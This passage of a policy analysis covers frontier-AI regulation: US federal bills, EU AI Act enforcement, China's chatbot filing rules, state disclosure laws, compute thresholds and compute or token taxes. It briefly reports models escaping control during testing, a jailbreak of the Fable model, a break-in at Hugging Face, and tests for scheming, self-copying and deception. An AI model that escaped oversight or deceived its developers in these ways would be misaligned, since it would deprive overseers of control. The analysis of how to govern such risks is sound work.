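Even if the law allowed an agency to refuse approval for a model, the agency would need good reasons. Judges can normally overturn a decision if the agency ignored the evidence or failed to explain itself, and the science of testing models is still weak, which could make a refusal hard to defend. A developer that won after a year in court might find its model obsolete. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process, which would still be better for companies than the "is informed" letter of June 2026.

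### What the developers propose

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing. The bill would also override some state laws.

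Anthropic's proposed bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to a company spokesperson cited in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

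The two texts are closer on emergency powers than this criticism suggests. The July bill used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and its emergency orders also required an imminent risk. But Anthropic's test would probably have ruled out the June action against Fable, because a jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws fell far short of $1 billion in imminent damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. The test would also make it hard to act on warning signs such as the Hugging Face break-in, which did far less harm than the test requires.

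Anthropic's draft would let developers pay the evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would not have removed the conflict of interest at Enron, because the auditor risked losing Enron as a client rather than losing a bonus.

OpenAI's blueprint also relies on private assessors but gives CAISI a larger role. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint's controls on releases would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. OpenAI accepts in principle that companies should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. The institute considers liability the part that would give the other duties consequences, but OpenAI has not turned the principle into a workable legal standard. The SAFE AI Act's rule on harm to third parties is more concrete.

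Companies and legislators have also disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July bill, preferred one set of rules to fifty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a September Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block models, and override state laws. By December, all three main bills had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state protections. This removes one of the industry's main reasons to support a federal law and may make the bills harder to pass.

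### Stricter bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced a bill in 2025 that would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to start its tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control, scheming by models and threats to critical infrastructure. A developer could not deploy a model without taking part. The bill is stricter than the revised FRONTIER Act because the government would do the testing itself, and it would work much faster than the SAFE AI Act. But it would not require developers to pass the tests, so the MONITOR Act is stricter about release.

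Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 23 September 2026 with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, officials would not have to decide whether a particular superintelligent model was safe, but they would need a way to recognise one before anybody had finished building it. In practice they would probably have to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier, such as training runs above a certain size or research without human supervision. The SAFE AI Act would already let CAISI restrict both.

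## Rules in force in the European Union, China and three US states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. China comes closer to licensing, because a company there cannot release a chatbot to the public until the authorities have accepted its filing, though they mainly examine the content of the chatbot's answers.

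### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets basic duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 51 of the Act applies the stricter rules by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach that threshold in about a month. The European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

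*Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers often know early because a large training run takes considerable planning, according to *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and does not have to delay the model's release while it waits for an answer. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply.

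The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks from its development, sale and use; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Developers that publish a model's weights have the same duties.

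Most leading developers show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Under the code, a company may continue to develop or use a model only if the company itself has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Under a licensing system, the licensing authority would decide this.

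### Powers to inspect, withdraw and fine

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and examine a model directly, including its source code. In the spring of 2026, before it had these powers, the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos. A spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" after August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

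Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a developer that fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion by ignoring a request. People disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it cannot, and that fines are the limit of its power. He is right that the penalty is financial and that people could still reach a withdrawn model over the internet, but the Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses.

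The Commission therefore has a power similar to withdrawing a licence, but it cannot refuse permission beforehand. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, a procedure Anthropic did not get when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable in June 2026. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office is small for this work. As of spring 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This may be partly why the office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "a first tool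 of choice" and says formal powers are reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

By early September, after the summer's break-ins, the European Commission had used its new powers to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not break out of. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

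The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it does not specify what happens when a model leaves a sealed test by itself. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal uncertainty. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing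 a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines arguments for and against applying the Act to AI systems that developers use only internally. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market, which seems to exclude internal use. But another passage treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover a coding agent that a developer's own staff use in Paris, but it might not cover one that only staff in San Francisco use.

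A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, and borrows a distinction from the EU's rules on chemicals, which treat small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than work on a product. Training a small model to study how deception arises would qualify, but using a model to improve the next commercial one probably would not. The line is hard to draw because a general discovery may later become part of a product, and some purely scientific projects are enormous.

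The Commission probably has a stronger case when the model involved, or a closely related one, was already on sale in the EU. The required risk assessment explicitly includes risks from development, so inspectors could treat a badly isolated test as a failure of that assessment. The case is weaker for OpenAI's unreleased research models. If the Court of Justice accepted the exemption for them, EU law would have the same gap as a US rule that applied only at release. Lagodinsky says the Act would then need updating.

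### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The rules require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

The company tests its service or hires someone to test it. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials review the file and try the service themselves, and the provincial office passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. If the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds the service to a public list. A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can usually complete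 a simpler registration with the provincial office.

A February 2024 technical standard set out the tests, and a similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version had these pass marks.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
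| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The standard lists 31 risks to test for. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Under the 2024 standard, companies were also asked to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but the standard set no pass mark for these dangers.

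By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services, and a year later for more than 700. Chinese law distinguishes a filing, which is supposed to put information on record, from a licence. In practice the filing works as a licence for public services, since a company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot without completing it, and officials can send it back. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and needed months to pass. Chinese developers have still released strong models in quick succession, though nobody knows how many they delayed or abandoned.

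China's filing requirement leaves out much of what worries people about frontier AI. The 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A model could therefore help design its successor, or escape during a test, without its developer ever having to file. The system shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch if it has staff in every province and a standard with numerical pass marks. Such a standard is easier to write for forbidden political content than for loss of control, because officials already know which answers they want to prevent.

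### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, according to AsiaOne, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Fable as an export. The Chinese draft would exempt technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

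Exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance while the government prepares the final list, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Export licences could keep a dangerous model from moving abroad, but they would not stop a company from training or using it in China.

According to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system omits.

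### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most duties on large developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

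A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use a model internally. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS compare the details.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
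|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

None of the three states can refuse permission for a release. California expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, while it is debatable whether the EU's law does. But California counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

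Legislators dropped most of the measures that would have restrained developers directly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the laws that passed includes a shutdown rule. California's legislators added compulsory audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. The RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor signed the act only after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with wording close to California's.

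CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed, while those that matched existing industry practice became law. Making a voluntary practice compulsory still has some value, because developers have backed away from voluntary commitments before. Under these laws, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change within 30 days and can face a penalty for breaking its published framework.

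### How a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Better algorithms weaken both the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the states' threshold of 10^26. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without crossing either threshold.

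DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with well under the European threshold of compute. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 with relatively little further training, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

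Distillation makes a count of training compute even less informative, because the count for a smaller model leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning as threats to the EU's threshold weeks after R1 was released.

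The count of training compute also leaves out the computing done when a model is used. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that letting models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance in simulated attacks on computer networks by up to 59%. Raising the token limit required no special skill from the user. A regulator who tested the model at the lower limit would have underestimated its abilities, even if the developer had reported its training compute accurately.

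The EU's rule on modified models has a similar weakness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a published model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. For a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch.

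The EU's threshold also covers a growing number of models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. Raising the threshold would spare developers needless work but miss models that use compute more efficiently, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and *Recital 111* calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. The Commission's research arm published six reports on these questions in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's July 2026 edition of the Act.

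### Revenue and capability as alternatives

A revenue threshold is easier to check, because accountants already audit the figure, and it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. It also spares universities and small start-ups. But revenue measures commercial success, which can come long after a model becomes dangerous. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion before it had a product to sell, so it would not have counted as a large developer in California. A developer that gives its best model away could also stay below the threshold.

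Capability thresholds come closest to measuring the danger itself. The US government uses one in its classified hacking test, and the EU can designate a model based on its benchmark results or number of business users. The disadvantage is that developers can't measure a model's abilities before training starts, though they already know roughly how much compute they will use.

A regulator could combine the two measures, using a low compute threshold to decide which developers must notify it and let it test their models, and the test results to decide which models face strict duties. The AI Act already allows most of this, since the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue for an exemption and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The approach depends on finding models that cross no threshold, whose developers have no duty to notify anyone, and on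 having enough testers to examine them.

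## Taxes on computing power and on tokens

Governments could also leave developers free to train and release models but charge them for doing so. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for the United States, from fees on data centres to a tax on layoffs. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns two broader ideas, a compute tax on the inputs to AI and a token tax on its output.

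### Slowing AI, replacing lost taxes or paying for oversight

A tax on AI can discourage risky development, replace revenue that governments lose when AI does the work of taxpayers, or pay for oversight. These aims require very different rates. Suppose developers spend $100 billion a year on computing. A tax of 0.1% would raise $100 million, as much as the June 2026 draft bill would have authorised for CAISI, and hardly any developer would change its plans. To slow development, a tax would have to be high enough to make companies buy much less computing. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that such a tax shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

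Most of the proposals in Congress are about jobs. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI replaced many workers, this revenue could fall just as the government needed more money to support them. Taxing profits would not fill the gap soon, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali.

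The evidence that AI will drain the budget is weak, however. Gordon and Patel describe a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that models several scenarios, including one in which automation displaces millions of workers. In every scenario, AI reduces projected federal debt after three decades by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the wealthy, even though the United States taxes income from capital lightly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, calculates in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that tax revenue would not fall unless labour's share of national income dropped by 5 percentage points in a single year, which has never happened.

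But these are national totals, and displaced workers could need more support than the extra growth would pay for. The historical comparison also holds only if AI replaces labour about as slowly as earlier machines did.

### How a compute tax would work

A government has to choose what to meter, which company owes the tax and who collects it. For rented computing, cloud companies could measure use and collect the tax, because they already record how long each customer uses their chips. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour, for a total of $14.4 million. With a 50% tax, the cloud company would add $7.2 million to the bill and send it to the tax office. The tax would apply to computing used for training and internal deployment as well as for models on sale.

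A developer that owns its data centres gets no such bill. Faivre and Cen say a government could close this loophole by also taxing companies' own use, at a fixed amount per unit because there is no sale price to take a percentage of. A charge per chip-hour would favour the newest chips, which do more work in an hour, so the unit might have to be the number of operations. Tax officials could compare the declared amount with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills. If a company declared only 1,000 chips for a data centre that drew 10 megawatts, officials would have good reason to inspect it.

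A tax on AI computing requires deciding which computing counts as AI, which is hard. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, gives the example of a chip that can train a language model or draw the graphics in a video game. Companies would relabel their work to avoid the tax if the definition were narrow, and a broad definition would extend the tax to almost anything with a processor.

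Taxing electricity avoids this problem because electricity can be metered without knowing what it is used for. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100 chips, the tax would add about 1 cent an hour per chip. That is 0.5% of a $2 hourly rental price, so the bill would not noticeably slow AI, though it would raise money for communities near data centres.

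A poor choice of unit can make a tax almost meaningless. Leahey (2026) points out that Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would put a price on "computational processing" and define a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Kilobytes measure data, which has little to do with the amount of computing. A model can work for hours on a question that fits into one kilobyte, while an ordinary program can copy thousands of kilobytes with almost no calculation.

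### How a token tax would work

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on the tokens that a model processes for customers. For example, at a rate of 10%, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 worth of tokens a customer uses. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it. Rates would differ between models and languages, because models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

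An AI company could cheat by under-reporting its tokens, including the hidden ones a model generates while it reasons, or by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it declares. Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage response. First, the cloud company checks the reported count against its own records. If that fails, the government taxes the company on the typical number of tokens for that kind of model, much as Norway taxes oil at a standard price. As a last resort, auditors examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems with the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which is the most intrusive.

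A simpler tax, set as a percentage of what customers pay, would avoid much of this because tax officials would mainly need the invoices, as they do for any sales tax. Officials would need to count tokens if the tax were a fixed charge per token, or if nobody paid for the service. In those cases, the proposal has two gaps. Google runs models in its own data centres, so no independent cloud company would check its count, and a business could download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. To find such businesses, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips.

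The most developed bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in August 2026. It would cover companies that develop foundation models or sell access to them (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, 2026). A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A company with tokens worth $12 billion and $10 billion in revenue from AI services would owe $300 million.

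These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care. A recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax, since the formula does not depend on why people lost their jobs.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the tax would help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job. That is true, but the effect would be small. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll taxes on most wages, which adds $4,590 to the cost of a $60,000 salary. If the company bought $60,000 of AI services instead and its supplier passed on the whole tax, the tax would add only $1,200 to $1,800.

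Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks that fixing the US tax code's bias towards capital over labour could do more good than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). A government could, for example, cut payroll taxes and recover the money by raising taxes on income from capital. That would remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with any kind of machine, so nobody would have to define AI. It would do little about dangerous models, though. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, denies that the US tax code has this bias.

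### Should businesses pay?

A working paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguishes between taxing a stock, such as the chips a company owns, and taxing a flow, such as the services those chips provide. They oppose taxing the stock for now because it discourages investment, and they compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They also want to limit token taxes to consumers, based on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government should generally tax what people finally consume and leave businesses to choose the cheapest way to produce it. If a drug company pays tax on its AI services, its drugs become more expensive, and any sales tax then applies to the higher price. Korinek sits unpaid on an economic council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

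Exempting businesses would defeat one of the main purposes of a token tax. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI agents would pay nothing, because it is a business customer. Irwin and colleagues would include the exemption, even though they describe taxes of this kind as a way to stop favouring machines over workers. Albrecht argues that a token tax with this exemption is just a sales tax on consumer services.

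Korinek and Lockwood discuss a reason to tax businesses on technology that replaces workers. If it is costly to compensate those workers afterwards, the tax could steer companies towards tools that make workers more productive. This would stop working once AI could do most jobs better than people.

They also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so that taxes on wages and consumption miss most of the economy. The government would then have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model, the best annual rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% of the capital each year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

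### Taxing training data

A data tax would charge developers for the material they train on. Faivre and Cen discuss it as a way to compensate writers and artists, whose work developers often use without paying for it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a charge of $1 per million tokens would have cost it $15 million. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing only data that AI did not generate, or exempting companies that pay creators.

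Neither version would do much about dangerous capabilities. If data generated by AI were exempt, developers would have another reason to train models on the answers of existing ones, which is how DeepSeek made its small reasoning models. A tax on the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters would target large models better, but it would effectively be a tax on training compute, which is roughly six times that product.

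### How much time would a compute tax buy?

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for a training run. A tax at rate *t* divides the computing it can afford by 1 + *t*, so a 50% tax leaves it with two-thirds as much. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every *T* months, the developer has to wait until that requirement has fallen by the same factor of 1 + *t*:

delay = *T* × log₂(1 + *t*)

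The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of eight months for *T* and its range of 5 to 14.

| Tax rate | Delay if *T* = 5 | Delay if *T* = 8 | Delay if *T* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 2.9 months | 4.7 months | 8.2 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 300% | 10 months | 16 months | 28 months |

A 50% tax would therefore delay a given capability by about 4.7 months. A delay of 18 months, which is how long most of the SAFE AI Act would take to come into effect, would require a tax of about 376%.

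The true delay is probably shorter, because budgets are not fixed. If a developer's budget doubles every year while the compute requirement halves every eight months, it catches up after 2.8 months. A rich company could also pay the tax and train on schedule. The tax could either slow or speed up the discovery of better algorithms, because developers would have less computing power for experiments but more to gain from finding such algorithms.

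A constant tax delays progress once and doesn't slow it afterwards. Under a permanent 50% tax, every new capability would arrive 4.7 months late, but the intervals between capabilities would stay the same. To halve the speed of progress in this model, the government would have to double 1 + *t* every 16 months, which means a tax of 700% after four years, and few governments could keep that up. A delay of a few months is still several times longer than the 30-day review in the June 2026 executive order, and it could be useful if regulators or researchers had something specific to finish in that time.

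### How high should the tax be?

A Pigouvian tax should equal the expected harm to others. Suppose a training run uses $1 billion of computing and the feared disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the run makes the disaster 0.01 percentage points more likely, the expected damage is $100 million and the right tax is 10%. If it makes the disaster a full percentage point more likely, the expected damage is $10 billion and the right tax is 1,000%. With *T* at eight months, the first tax would delay the capability by about a month and the second by more than two years. Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm inherently speculative, so a regulator could not easily defend either rate.

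A uniform tax also suits compute less well than carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, while the danger added by a unit of compute varies between training runs. If one developer spends $1 billion on the first model that can shut down a power grid, and four others spend $1 billion each to match it a few months later, all five pay the same tax, even though the first run probably increased the danger most.

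A government could tax only training runs near or above the size of the largest one so far, at a rate that rises steeply with size. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a post from the time of GPT-4, thezvi recommends a tax on training that grows faster than the size of the run. If the tax grew with the square of the compute, doubling the compute would quadruple the tax. He opposes a fixed charge for each use of a model because it would lead users to make fewer requests to more powerful models, giving developers a reason to build such models.

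A steep tax on the largest runs would still miss an advance that came from a better algorithm, as with DeepSeek's R1. It would also tax the four later developers too little. Each of them adds another copy of a dangerous model that could be stolen and another set of tests that can go wrong, and the break-ins of 2026 happened at several companies. Some harm increases with the amount of computing, so a sensible schedule might combine a low rate for all large-scale computing with a much higher rate for runs that exceed the current record.

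No tax schedule could stop a disaster already under way because, as thezvi points out, tax collectors work far more slowly than an AI system that has escaped control.

### Setting a price or setting a limit

A tax leaves the amount of computing uncertain, while a cap leaves the cost uncertain. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when a regulator doesn't know companies' costs. For AI, think of developers giving up units of computing. Each unit they give up prevents some harm but also costs them and their customers something. The advantage of a tax over a cap is

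*s*²(*B″* + *C″*) / (2*C″*²)

Here *s*² is the variance of the marginal cost (the cost of giving up one more unit), which measures how wrong the regulator's estimate of that cost is likely to be. *C″* is how quickly the marginal cost rises. *B″* is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit given up prevents less harm than the one before. If the result is positive, the tax is better.

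Suppose the regulator's estimate is typically wrong by $10 million per unit, so *s*² is 100, and each unit costs $4 million more to give up than the last, so *C″* is 4. The result depends on how sharply the harm changes.

| | Harm changes gradually | Harm changes sharply |
|---|---|---|
| *B″* | −1 | −16 |
| Calculation | 100 × (−1 + 4) / 32 | 100 × (−16 + 4) / 32 |
| Advantage of the tax | $9.4 million | −$37.5 million |

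Suppose giving up computing turns out to cost $10 million more per unit than the regulator expected. Developers still give up the planned amount under a cap, but under a tax they give up 2.5 units less because paying the tax is cheaper. That flexibility is worth $12.5 million. But the additional computing does more harm than the regulator allowed for, by $3.1 million in the first case and $50 million in the second.

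Catastrophic risk resembles the second case if a disaster becomes much more likely beyond some level of capability, because going slightly over that level would do far more damage than a cap could. If instead each run adds about the same small chance of disaster, the harm changes gradually, however terrible the disaster would be, and under the rule a high tax is better. Not knowing where the dangerous level lies also makes the expected harm change more gradually, because it spreads that harm over a wide range of levels.

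The formula assumes that errors in estimating cost are unrelated to errors in estimating harm, which is doubtful for AI. A breakthrough that made computing more valuable than officials expected would probably make it more dangerous too. Developers would then pay the tax and train more when restraint mattered most. This strengthens the case for a cap on the largest training runs, such as the limits on inputs in the SAFE AI Act, even if the government taxes smaller ones.

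### The cost to useful work

A compute tax also makes beneficial uses of AI more expensive. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gave drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection as examples, according to PYMNTS. ITIF expects the higher costs to discourage firms, especially smaller ones, from adopting AI at a time when US productivity is forecast to grow only 1.4% a year.

An exemption for smaller training runs would protect most specialised models, which need far less compute than a frontier model. It would not help a drug company that relies on a frontier model, because the model's supplier would pass on some of the tax. Whether the tax is worth that cost depends on the harm it prevents. Michel quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling a tax on computing a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. People who don't want to slow automation have much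 less reason to accept the cost, especially since Korinek, as Albrecht reports, expects the tax to raise only "a little bit of money".

Albrecht adds that computing may deserve a subsidy, because companies that improve AI also help others who never pay them, but he is not confident enough in such arguments to recommend one. The rate of a Pigouvian tax should reflect benefits to outsiders as well as harms, so large benefits would justify a lower rate. But a vaccine discovered with AI does not reduce the damage from a stolen model, and the people who benefit from the vaccine may not be the people harmed by the stolen model.

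Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for models that do well on safety tests, which would encourage safety more directly than rewarding companies for using fewer chips. They warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

### Moving the computing abroad

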